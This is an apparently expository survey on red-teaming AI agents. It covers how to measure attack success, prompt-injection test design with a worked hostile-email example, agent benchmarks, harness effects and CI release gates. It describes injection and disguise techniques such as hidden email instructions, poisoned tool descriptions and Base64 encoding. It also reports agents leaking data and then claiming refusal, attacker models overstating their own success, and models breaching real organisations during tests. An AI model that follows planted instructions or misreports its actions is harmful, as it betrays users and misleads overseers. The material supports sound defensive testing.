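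Chouldechova and colleagues reply that standardisation is not enough, because one scorer can make different errors on different targets. In their example, two targets both fail half the time, and the scorer correctly labels about 80% of each target's replies. Its errors are mostly false alarms on one target and mostly missed failures on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They recommend checking the scorer separately on each target and each attack method.

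A comparison within one setup, and with that check, can still be informative. *The Great Pretender* tested a stricter rule for success, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used only ten requests, so one changed result moved a rate by ten points. Together with the reversal that Feng and colleagues found, it suggests that a ranking may hold when the success rule changes but not when the number of attempts changes.

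*PACE* (2026), a study of defences for agents that use tools, is an example of careful comparison. It doesn't combine success rates from different benchmarks, because each defines success differently. It also reports technical failures as a separate rate and removes any result from the main table if more than 5% of its cases failed for technical reasons. To compare systems, it specifies McNemar's paired test on identical cases with identical settings.

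McNemar's test uses only the cases where two systems differ. Suppose system A fails on 12 of 100 objectives and system B on five, and four of those failures are on the same objectives. Then only A fails on eight objectives, and only B fails on one. If the systems were equally safe, each of these nine objectives would be equally likely to be failed by A or by B, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that B resists this attack better. Totals of 12 and five from two unrelated sets of 100 objectives would be weaker evidence, because one set might have been harder.

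An open search needs no rate at all, because one reproducible conversation proves that a failure can happen.

### A scorecard for three models

Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, gives a small example of the scorecards that developers see. Fox, who works at Microsoft, ran the AI Red Teaming Agent on a demonstration chatbot for a fictional outdoor shop. The chatbot looks up products in a database and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Fox tried three models in the same application:

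| Model | Where it ran | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Ollama, software for running open models | 2% |
| Hermes 3, 3 billion parameters | Ollama | 12.5% |

Only the Hermes result comes with counts. The agent made 16 attempts each on hate and self-harm and 12 each on sexual content and violence. Seven of the 56 attempts succeeded, which gives the 12.5% rate, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 24%. The true interval is probably wider, because the agent sends the same questions both plainly and in disguise, so the attempts are not all independent.

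If the other two models also faced 56 attempts, Llama's 2% was a single success. Zero successes in 56 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the scan doesn't establish a difference between GPT-4o-mini and Llama, though Hermes does look worse than both.

The test conditions also differed between models. Azure filters the prompts and replies of the models it hosts, and Fox reports that its content filter caught many of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The models on Ollama had no such filter. The 0% result therefore describes GPT-4o-mini and the filter together, and can't be used to rank the models themselves. Fox expected GPT-4o-mini to score 0% without Azure's filter too, because of its safety training, but didn't run that test.

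The results for each subject and level of disguise are based on even fewer attempts. Five of the 16 self-harm attempts on Hermes succeeded, and Fox suggests that the model had less safety training on that subject. The questions may also have been harder to recognise as harmful. None of the 16 hate attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. The success rate rose from 8% for simple disguises to 12.5% for moderate ones and 19% for difficult ones, but these figures come from two, two and three successes.

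One of the difficult successes is doubtful. When asked about making a gun from carbon fibre, the chatbot recommended a satellite navigation device and advised against using the shop's trekking poles. The scorer counted this as a success because the chatbot had tried to answer. A stricter scorer would have counted six successes for Hermes, or 10.7%. That one verdict changes the rate by 1.8 percentage points, about as much as the gap between Llama and GPT-4o-mini.

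Fox recommends a much more comprehensive scan before using any new model in a real product. That scan would need about 150 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to rule out a 2% attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini.

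## Probing agents that use tools

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or paying a bill. Testers can detect a chatbot's failure by reading its reply, but an agent's reply to the user may look ordinary when the evidence of failure is an email it sent to a stranger.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives in material the agent reads rather than from the user. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious route. Many agents learn what a tool does from its accompanying short description. The model treats that description as trustworthy, so a dishonest toolmaker can write instructions into it.

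Whether an attack works also depends on facts outside the conversation. An assistant that can read mail but not send it can't forward a stolen file, even if an attacker has fooled it. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may act today on an instruction it stored last week. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests agents that keep their instructions and memories in files. Some of its cases check whether an attacker can get text into those files, and others check whether planted text later leads to a harmful action. Attacks on the coding agent Codex succeeded 65% of the time in both kinds of case. The researchers drew the cases from attacks collected by their automated search, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary attack would work.

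### One email, from inbox to tool call

Suppose a company wants to test an email assistant. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages, one of which looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains hidden instructions to forward a confidential contract to an outside address.

To run this safely, the tester builds a test environment that replicates the assistant's normal surroundings with simulated tools. The tools look real to the assistant, but the "send" tool only adds an entry to the tester's own database. The tester fills the mailbox with some ordinary messages, the hostile one, and a fake contract containing a canary, which is a string of characters that appears nowhere else. If the canary turns up in an outgoing message, the contract has leaked. The environment also records every tool call in order, including the recipient and contents of each email.

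A test case of this kind can fit in one short file. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents connected to business software, the file contains a list of the tools the agent may use and the user's harmless request, which must not hint at the attack. It also describes a successful attack, such as an email to a particular address, and proper completion of the user's task.

During the run, the assistant opens the messages and reads the hidden text along with everything else. If it takes the text for an instruction, it searches for the contract and calls the send tool. Then it writes the summary, and the employee notices nothing. The tester searches the record for a message to the outside address and checks it for the canary. Before the next run, the tester resets the mailbox so that the assistant doesn't start with the contract already in its sent folder.

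A "no leak" result isn't evidence that the assistant resisted the attacker if it can't use the search tool well enough to find the contract. To check for this kind of failure, the tester can remove the hostile message and repeat the request, to see whether the assistant can summarise a mailbox at all. The tester can also openly ask the assistant, as the user, to send the contract to the outside address.

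### Scoring the action instead of the answer

The assistant's reply and its actions can disagree in several ways:

| Reply to the employee | Record of tool calls | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary summary | The assistant sent the contract | Yes |
| A claim to have forwarded the contract | No call to the send tool | No, though the reply is false |
| A refusal to forward anything | The assistant sent the contract, then refused | Yes |
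| An ordinary summary | The assistant tried to send it, and a permission check stopped the call | It fooled the model but did no harm |

A scorer that reads only the replies would get the first three wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently refused after the fact. They suspect that these agents issue several tool calls in one batch and so don't consider the consequences of each.

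The failure rate depends on whether it is measured before or after the permission check. Suppose the assistant tries to send the contract in 30 runs out of 100, and the check stops 24 of the attempts. The attack success rate is 30% for the model and 6% for the product. A company deciding whether to release the product needs the 6% figure, but it also needs the 30% figure because someone may later loosen the permissions.

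The easiest way to score actions is to check the environment after the run with a fixed rule, such as one that inspects the sent folder. But some violations don't change the environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can return a correct and harmless answer after opening resources it had no right to use. The email assistant might read through the personnel files while looking for the contract, fail to find it, and give up. The mailbox would look untouched, and the intrusion would appear only in the record of calls.

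Reading that record can take judgment, since an email to an outside address may be what the user wanted. Testers sometimes give this job to a model, but a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the model can do it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models label stored records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

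### A list of prohibited actions

Someone has to decide which actions count as failures before any can be scored. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, the Foundry service that runs PyRIT's attacks, first drafts a list of prohibited actions for the agent being tested and its tools. For the email assistant, the list might include sending confidential files outside the company and deleting messages without the user's approval. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, a person then reviews the list, edits it if necessary and confirms it.

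Foundry generates its probes from the confirmed list. In Microsoft's example, it reverses the text, encodes it in Base64 and hides it in material the agent reads, over as many as five turns. It then uses the same list to decide which attacks succeeded. Separate evaluators check whether the agent leaked sensitive data and whether it kept to its assigned task.

The review lets a company test its assistant against the company's own rules. One company may want its assistant to answer customers without asking for approval, while another forbids it. The rules have to be specific, because a company can't ban an email assistant from sending email altogether. A usable rule specifies which content and recipients it covers and whose approval is needed.

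Foundry uses the same list to aim probes and to identify prohibited actions. If the list omits an action, Foundry neither aims probes at it nor counts it as prohibited, so the results won't show the omission. A reviewer who starts from a machine-written draft may correct its entries without thinking of missing ones. Microsoft's sample code also passes the generated list straight to the run, so the review happens only if the operator stops to do it.

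The cloud service can test only models on Azure and agents hosted in Foundry. A company whose assistant runs elsewhere has to build its own environment, perhaps using Microsoft's RAMPART.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation of PyRIT

*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* examines how far PyRIT can test agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released it on 15 June 2026 after working with the AI Exchange of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. The researchers ran PyRIT in an isolated environment against GPT-4 and other OpenAI models. They wrote scripts for attacks such as persuading an agent to keep temporary administrator rights, planting false memories and misusing tools. They then compared PyRIT's features with the requirements in the two organisations' guide to red-teaming agents.

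The researchers rated PyRIT's coverage of the core work it was built for (sending prompts, holding multi-turn conversations, scoring and logging) above 95%. They rated its support for testing an agent's replies to hostile prompts at 80%, and its support for checking what the agent's whole system did at 40%. These percentages are best read as expert judgments, since they don't correspond to a count of tests passed.

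The low rating follows from the evaluation's main finding that PyRIT "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". If an agent writes that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can score the sentence but doesn't check whether the agent called the firewall's controls. A follow-up article, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), advises teams to collect the actual tool calls from the software that runs the agent and compare them with what the agent wrote.

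The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that roles, permissions and memories in such tests are simulated, and its own scripts have the same limitation. One includes a claim that the target has been promoted to administrator, and another includes a reminder of a permission the target never received. No role or stored memory backs these claims. The scripts can therefore show whether a model accepts a false statement in a prompt, but not whether a false memory would persist into the next session.

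An appendix describes a test with 20 prompts on false memories and 20 on tool misuse, and lists 18 and 19 refusals respectively. Readers should be wary of citing these figures. They are probably illustrations, because they appear under the heading of expected output and running the test is still among the next steps. Real results from 20 prompts would also be weak evidence. The predicted failure rate for a well-guarded model is less than 5%, but zero failures in 20 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

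The evaluation appeared about five weeks before PyRIT 1.0.0, and parts of it describe an older version of the toolkit. It refers throughout to orchestrators, which PyRIT replaced in version 0.10, and its criticism that PyRIT lacks a curated library of attacks seems outdated now that PyRIT offers packaged scenarios. The main finding looks more durable, because none of the changes Rubinlake lists for version 1.0.0 lets PyRIT observe an agent's tool calls. Foundry fills part of the gap with its evaluator for prohibited actions. Outside Foundry, an operator can use PyRIT to plant the hostile email, but has to connect the scorer to the assistant's own logs.

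### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for indirect prompt injection, was built to test agents that use tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its design. The agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each of the more than 900 tests pairs a user's request, such as summarising unread mail for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. After each run, AgentDojo applies fixed rules to the state of the environment to check whether, for example, money has moved. It also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to check that the agent can carry them out.

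*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that several defences now stop nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with little loss of usefulness. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program and strictly controls where information can flow, so a hostile email is unlikely to add a step to the program.

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes defending agents look easier than it is. Only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill from a named file can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money. AgentDojo's documents and messages also rarely contain instructions that the agent ought to follow, whereas real websites and messages from colleagues often do. A defence can therefore ignore every instruction it finds in AgentDojo with almost no effect on the agent's performance.

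AgentDyn, a successor to AgentDojo, keeps its structure but changes the tasks. It has 60 user requests in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, each combined with nine or ten attacks, making 560 cases. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

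The defences did much worse here. Simple ones, such as repeating the user's request after every tool call, weren't effective. Filters had trouble telling helpful instructions from hostile ones, and the agents' success at their tasks fell almost to zero. Systems that held the agent to its first plan couldn't adapt. Li and colleagues judged none of the nine defences in their main comparison fit for real use.

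An attack success rate should be reported alongside a task completion rate, because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL scored zero on attack success with every model, and also zero on completing the user's task. The result may be unfair to CaMeL, which needs detailed policies written for each setting. *AutoDojo* excludes CaMeL from its own AgentDyn tests for that reason. But a company that wanted to use CaMeL would have to write those policies too.

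High usefulness alone doesn't show that an agent is safe either, because the agent can finish the user's task and also obey the attacker. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tests whether an agent can both complete its task and contain the attack, using 128 cases that range from setting up credentials to recovering from a security incident.

DTap, from Chen and colleagues, is a much larger successor. It imitates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and has 3,876 attack tasks, each with its own check of what happened in the environment. Building it took over 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's toolkit. Claude Code, the most resistant agent, had an attack success rate of about 25%. Instructions in tool descriptions and in installable "skills" worked more often than instructions in emails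 and documents. Agents were easier to attack through email and calendars than through payment and booking services, where they often ignored even obvious injections.

These rates describe attacks chosen for their strength, since an automated attacker refined each one against a stand-in agent before the researchers tried it on the others. Chen and colleagues also criticise AgentDojo as static and say it simply appends hostile text to a tool's output. This seems overstated, because *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes AgentDojo as having tools that change the environment and injections placed inside realistic content.

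Newer models can do far better on other tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relays figures that Anthropic published in July. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Because Anthropic's own model did best in this comparison, independent tests would be stronger evidence, as would human red-teaming contests like the one in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

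A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, almost twice the reported rate. Some cases are therefore probably much harder than others, as with Best-of-N jailbreaking. The test that gave Opus 5's 2% and the DTap test that gave Claude Code's 25% used different attacks, tasks and software around the model, so the two rates don't show that the problem has shrunk by a factor of twelve.

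### The code around the model

That software is the agent's harness. It assembles the text the model reads, keeps the history, passes tool calls to the tools and determines when the agent stops. Two agents that use the same model can behave differently because their harnesses handle these tasks differently.

*How good is your harness?* statistically separated the harness's effect on scores from the model's on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents. Choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. The tasks involved no attacker, so the result doesn't directly establish anything about red-teaming.

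TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes a test by the security company Lasso Security of how the attacking agent's harness, rather than the target's, affects attacks. Lasso ran five attacker models on two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source deepagents, with the same instructions, tools and targets. Each of the ten combinations attempted 20 missions five times, for 1,000 attacks in all. The targets were simulated applications in areas such as finance and healthcare, and the missions were to extract the applications' instructions, obtain private information or elicit harmful content.

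Underhill (2026) found in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* that the two harnesses performed almost equally well when averaged over all the models, but that individual models differed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same success rate on both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals but was better at extracting instructions on one harness and at eliciting harmful content on the other. Kimi K2.6 won 22 times on deepagents and once on Anthropic's harness.

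Kimi's result is the most striking but the least general. Anthropic's harness uses Anthropic's own message format, so Lasso needed a translation layer for other companies' models. This layer cut Kimi's attacks off after an average of one turn, compared with 14.3 turns on deepagents. Such a fault matters to testers because a broken connection can look like a secure target. But the result is evidence of incompatibility and gives little information about how two working harnesses compare.

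Azure's content filter blocked around 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks on four missions when they came through deepagents, but none when they came through Anthropic's harness, even though the filter settings were the same. The two harnesses arrange their requests differently, which apparently affected what the filter blocked.

Lasso also let the attackers judge their own success. They reported 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Relying on those reports would have put the success rate at 42% instead of 25%. Michael Sromin of Lasso advises testers to use planted canaries where they can and to keep the judge separate from the attacker.

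Lasso's study therefore shows that the harness can matter as much as the model, or more, but only for some attackers. It doesn't show how much the target's harness matters. DTap's wide gap between Google's toolkit and Claude Code suggests a large effect, but the agents also ran on different models, which may account for some of the gap. A tester could measure the effect on the email assistant by changing only the harness and keeping the model, mailbox and attacks fixed. Until testers do this routinely, they should report the model and the harness version with any rate they publish, as Sromin recommends, according to TechTalks.

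### Keeping the test contained

When an injection probe succeeds, the agent has taken a harmful action. For example, if the agent's tool for sending files is real, a successful probe leaks a real file, and a large run may repeat this hundreds of times with nobody watching.

Simulated tools prevent such leaks only if the agent can't reach anything else. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, produced a malicious package for the Python index PyPI that ran on 15 systems.

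These were tests of hacking ability, so the model was supposed to attack something. An email assistant isn't supposed to and usually has weaker tools, so the breaches don't suggest that injection tests often end in break-ins. But the breaches show that even an experienced developer can be wrong about what a test environment connects to.

Anyone who tests with live tools should therefore enforce limits outside the model. In Lasso's study, both harnesses had access to files and web search, and TechTalks reports that the researchers told the attacker to use only the tool for messaging its target. Because a model can ignore such an instruction, the tester should also use a network with no route to the internet. For the email assistant, the tester can use a mail server that delivers only to test addresses, and passwords that work nowhere else. The attacker model needs the same restrictions if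 it has tools of its own. Microsoft describes Foundry's environment for agent tests as "minimally sandboxed", so its operators should check which of the agent's tools still reach real systems.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a stage called shadow mode between simulation and release. The agent receives real inputs, but the system blocks and records any action that would change something. This exposes the agent to messages that testers would not have thought to write.

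Shadow mode can miss attacks that work in stages. In one of DTap's cases, one planted item gets the agent to replace the user's emergency contact with the attacker, and another gets it to send a deposit to the emergency contact. If shadow mode blocks the contact change, the agent looks up the contact, finds the original person and tries to pay them. The record then shows an odd attempted payment to a friend or relative instead of a theft.

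## How probing is built into development and deployment

Teams repeat their probes when an engineer changes the code, before a release, on a schedule after the release, and after an incident. They do this because an email assistant that passes its tests in March may run on a different model, with new tools and instructions, by June.

### When probes run

Many software teams use continuous integration (CI), a system that automatically tests every change an engineer proposes and can block the change if a test fails. Engineers have to wait for the results, so the tests must be small, perhaps five hostile emails with ten runs each. The engineer who made the change fixes a failure like any other bug. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* suggests that an engineer who gives an agent a new tool can add a safety test for it in the same change.

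A full scan on every change would be slow and expensive. vsriramdas recommends optional quick scans on the developer's own computer and letting a technical lead decide when a change needs a full scan.

Full scans make most sense before a release, when they can run overnight. Switching models is a common reason to run one. When xAI's Grok 4.3 arrived in Foundry, Microsoft (2026) told customers to run their own evaluations before moving to it, because it carried a higher jailbreak risk than some other models available there. vsriramdas describes a program that runs PyRIT from a settings file. It starts with plain requests, moves on to encoded requests, reworded requests and whole conversations, and ends with a pass or a fail. Someone also needs to read the flagged conversations, since some will be false alarms. The person responsible for the release can then approve it, delay it for repairs,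 or ship a reduced version, such as an assistant that can read email but not send it.

After release, an agent's behaviour can change even if its code doesn't, for example when the provider updates the model or someone adds documents to the store the agent consults. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and others every six months, with extra scans after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Each scan repeats the original attacks and adds any developed since. The security team compares the results with earlier ones and passes failures to the agent's developers.

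The same guidance calls it a security regression if an agent passed every test at launch but fails new attacks after a model update. That doesn't follow, because the old version might have failed those attacks too. The team can check by running them on the old version, if it is still available.

Microsoft recommends running scheduled probes in a "purple environment", a separate copy of the live system with similar resources. This protects customers, but the results apply to the live agent only as long as the copy has the same model, tools and permissions.

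After an incident, the team handling it first has to reproduce the failure, then fix it and check that the fix also stops variations on the attack. The team can then add the attack to the CI tests so that it runs on every later change.

Reproducing a failure can take many runs. Suppose a malicious newsletter causes the assistant to forward a contract once in 20 attempts. The team makes a repair, runs the attack ten times and sees no leak. Even without the repair, the chance of seeing no leak in ten runs would be 0.95^10, or 60%. The team needs 59 runs without a leak to bring that chance below 5%.

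### Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent

The AI Red Teaming Agent packages PyRIT for teams that don't want to assemble its parts. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced the agent as a public preview in April 2025. A team can run scans from its own computer or in Foundry's cloud.

For a local scan, the operator supplies the target, which can be a model's address or a short function that passes each prompt to an application and returns the reply. The operator then chooses risk categories and attack strategies. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, the default is ten objectives in each of four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The tool sends these 40 prompts undisguised.

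Each attack strategy adds a converted copy of every prompt. Microsoft groups the strategies by how much effort they require from an attacker. Its standard "easy" group contains Base64, reversed text and Morse code. The "moderate" group puts the request into the past tense, and the "difficult" group does the same and then encodes the result in Base64. Selecting all three groups produces five converted versions of each prompt in addition to the original, so 40 prompts become 40 × 6 = 240 attempts. At the maximum of 100 objectives per category, the total is 2,400.

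A model then judges the replies, and the tool calculates attack success rates for each category, each level of difficulty and each combination of the two. Below these summaries, the scorecard lists every prompt and reply with a severity label and a short reason. With the default settings, each strategy gets only ten attempts per category, so one verdict changes the strategy's success rate in that category by ten percentage points. A "difficult" strategy won't necessarily succeed more often than an easy one, since some targets can't decode Base64.

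For cloud runs in Foundry, the operator creates a "red team", a folder for runs that share risk categories. To test an agent, the operator selects a version of it and confirms the list of prohibited actions. Foundry then generates the attacks, runs them and stores the results, which staff can compare across runs. Staff can also start runs from CI or schedule them at set intervals.

Foundry removes the harmful prompts from the results of cloud runs so developers and managers don't have to see them. This also makes it harder for engineers to reproduce and fix a failure.

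According to Microsoft, the test for leaked data looks for text in a sensitive format, such as a bank account number, whether or not the number is real. If an agent invents an account number to satisfy a persistent user, the test records a leak even though no customer's data has escaped. The agent may still need fixing, but not because of its access to the database.

The tool's release status depends on which part a team uses. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the older Foundry portal still called it a preview and advised against using previews in production. The instructions for cloud runs had no preview label in May. The AI Wire's *Microsoft makes Foundry Local generally available, extends AI Red Teaming Agent* (2026) reported a public preview of local scans for models that run on a user's own device. The model stays on the device, while Azure writes the attacks and scores the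 replies. The preview seems mainly to make local scans more convenient, since Fox had already used the tool in 2025 on models running in Ollama.

It has large gaps in which agents it can test. According to documentation from December 2025, it doesn't support agents hosted outside Foundry, Foundry's own workflow agents, or tools that control a browser or a computer. The simulated tools can return invented data but can't imitate how a real service behaves when an agent changes something in it. Microsoft describes the tests for data leaks and prohibited actions as English-only and limited to a single turn, although its sample code for prohibited actions sets five turns.

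Microsoft also warns of false positives and recommends that people review the results before acting on them. A team that automatically blocks releases based on the scorecard skips that review.

### RAMPART

Microsoft released RAMPART (Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming) in May 2026 for engineers to write safety tests while they build an agent. It uses PyRIT for its attacks. It is an add-on to pytest, a common Python testing tool, so engineers can run safety tests with the same command as their other tests.

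To test the email assistant, an engineer first writes an adapter, code that opens a session with the assistant, passes messages to it and reports what it did. The engineer also specifies where to hide the hostile text. RAMPART has built-in support for some locations, such as Microsoft's OneDrive file storage, and engineers can write support for others. The engineer then provides an ordinary user request, such as "summarise this morning's messages", and an evaluator that checks for a particular event, such as a call to the send tool with an address outside the company.

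When the test starts, RAMPART plants the hostile text and sends the request. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, RAMPART applies the evaluator after every turn and stops if the event has occurred or the conversation has reached its limit. The test then passes or fails, but if the connection to the agent breaks, RAMPART records an error instead of a safe or unsafe result.

RAMPART can also test whether the agent does what it should, such as finishing the summary. Microsoft calls these tests "probes", although elsewhere the word usually means an attack attempt. These tests are useful because an agent that refuses every request would pass every attack test. An engineer can use the same evaluator in both kinds of test. For example, a call to the send tool counts as unsafe if a hostile email prompted it and as safe if the user requested it.

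This design fills part of the gap that the Cloud Security Alliance found in PyRIT, which can't check an agent's tool calls on its own. RAMPART can check them if the adapter reports them. A pass based on the reply alone is weak evidence, and RAMPART's summary shows whether each verdict is based on the reply alone, on tool calls, or on tool calls and their effects.

An engineer can turn a red team's finding directly into one of these tests by storing the hostile text that worked and describing the harmful action, then run the test on every later change. The user's messages should also stay fixed. RAMPART can have a language model write them, but a different result might then come from a different conversation instead of a change in the agent.

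According to IT Brew, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team behind RAMPART, says it is useful to vary and repeat attacks because an agent may refuse the first two times and comply on the third, and real attackers will also keep trying. He expects teams to use RAMPART in CI, before releases, and for ongoing regression tests.

RAMPART was at version 0.1.0 in May 2026, and its documentation listed only one type of attack, cross-prompt injection, with more to follow. RAMPART also has nine labels for types of harm, including jailbreaks and memory poisoning, but these only sort the results, so an engineer who wants a jailbreak test still has to write it.

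### What a release gate decides

A release gate is an automatic check that blocks a new version when a test result crosses a set limit. In the example from Microsoft's *CI Integration*, a test runs ten times and passes if the agent behaves safely in at least 80% of the runs. The team cares about the agent's underlying safety rate, but the rate in ten runs can be quite different by chance.

Suppose the agent resists a certain hostile email 70% of the time, and the runs are independent. It passes if it is safe in eight, nine or ten runs out of ten. The probability is

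45 × 0.7^8 × 0.3^2 + 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 + 0.7^10,

where 45 and 10 are the numbers of ways to place two unsafe runs or one among the ten. The three terms are about 23%, 12% and 3%, so an agent that falls short of the policy passes 38% of the time. By the same calculation, an agent that is safe 90% of the time fails about 7% of the time.

More runs reduce both errors:

| Runs | Agent safe 70% of the time: passes | Agent safe 80% of the time: passes | Agent safe 90% of the time: fails |
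|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 68% | 7% |
| 20 | 24% | 63% | 4% |
| 50 | 8% | 58% | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 56% | 0.1% |

The middle column barely improves with more runs, because an agent whose true rate is right at the limit will still pass a little more than half the time.

A team could raise the limit instead of adding runs, but this reduces one type of error and increases the other. If the agent has to be safe in at least nine of the ten runs, the 70% agent passes only 15% of the time, but the 90% agent now fails 26% of the time.

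Extra runs quickly add to testing time. A suite of 50 tests with 100 runs each needs 5,000 sessions with the agent. At two minutes per session and 20 sessions at a time, that takes more than eight hours, which might be acceptable before a release but not on every code change. A team can save some of this time by stopping a test once its outcome is certain. For example, if at least 80% of ten runs must be safe, the test can stop after a third unsafe run because it can no longer pass.

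False alarms also accumulate across a suite. If an agent is safe 90% of the time on each of 30 independent tests, and each test wrongly fails it 7% of the time, at least one test will fail in 89% of attempts to merge a change. Engineers will be tempted to rerun the failed test, but allowing three tries raises the pass rate of the agent that is safe only 70% of the time to 76%. It is better to add the new runs to the old ones and judge the total.

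These calculations assume that RAMPART applies the 80% rule as its example describes, but the documentation is contradictory. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* says, in the same list, that a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 80% of the runs to be safe and that any unsafe run makes the whole group fail. Its sample report is consistent with both rules, because the failed test had one unsafe run out of two and would fail under either.

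An agent that is safe 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing a ten-run test under the 80% rule, but a 35% chance if all ten runs must be safe. The stricter rule may apply in practice because pytest counts each run as a separate test and signals failure to the CI system if any test fails. Microsoft says that RAMPART leaves these signals unchanged. A team can check which rule its own setup applies by testing a dummy agent built to misbehave once in ten runs.

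RAMPART counts technical errors against the pass rate but leaves them out of the attack success rate. If seven runs are safe and three end in errors, the pass rate is 70% and the gate blocks the release, while the attack success rate is 0%. Blocking the release is cautious and probably right, since nobody knows what the agent would have done in those three runs. But the engineer should repair the connection rather than look for a weakness in the agent.

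### Why severe failures need their own rule

An average safety rate can hide a scenario that fails every time. Suppose an agent handles nine of a suite's ten scenarios safely in every run but always forwards a confidential contract in the tenth. Its average safety rate is 90%, so it passes an 80% threshold applied to the whole suite. RAMPART's example avoids this problem by setting the threshold for each test separately.

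Even for a single test, an 80% pass threshold is far too low for a serious harm. An agent that just meets it would fail on one hostile email in five. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten emails would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold may be reasonable for a minor fault, such as an unwanted change in the tone of a summary.

The gate that vsriramdas proposes allows no critical findings and up to three high-severity ones, and requires the agent to resist more than 70% of the attacks. Teams can set stricter limits for some risks, such as leaked data, than for others, such as misinformation.

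A limit on the number of high-severity findings penalises thorough testing. If each attack has a 1% chance of producing such a finding, a scan of 100 attacks will stay within a limit of three about 98% of the time, but a scan of 1,000 attacks on the same agent will do so only about 1% of the time. A developer under pressure could pass the gate by running a smaller scan, so the gate should also set the number of attacks.

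A rule of zero critical findings has the opposite problem, because it is too lenient when there are few runs. An agent that leaks the contract in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of getting through ten runs without a leak, a 37% chance for 100 runs and a 5% chance for 300. By default, RAMPART requires every run to be safe, but with few runs this can still let a dangerous agent through.

A zero-failure rule also depends on a very accurate scorer. If the scorer wrongly flags 3% of safe runs, 300 safe runs will produce about nine false alarms, and practically no agent will pass. Severe harms are therefore best tested with evaluators that check for a definite event, such as an outgoing message containing a planted canary. Where that isn't possible, a person can review each alarm before it blocks the release.

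A team shouldn't rely on the agent's good behaviour at all to prevent the worst outcomes. No practical number of test runs can show that the agent will never send the contract, but a permission check outside the model can stop the message. The gate can then test both the agent's behaviour and the permission check.

### Continuous attack and repair at OpenAI and Google

Companies that build their own models can retrain them on the attacks that worked, as well as block a release. A business that rents a model has to rely on other measures, such as instructions, filters and permissions.

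OpenAI uses automated red-teaming on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, whose agent mode reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the effort as a way to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. The attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, looks for prompt injections that lead the agent into complex harmful tasks, which can run to hundreds of steps.

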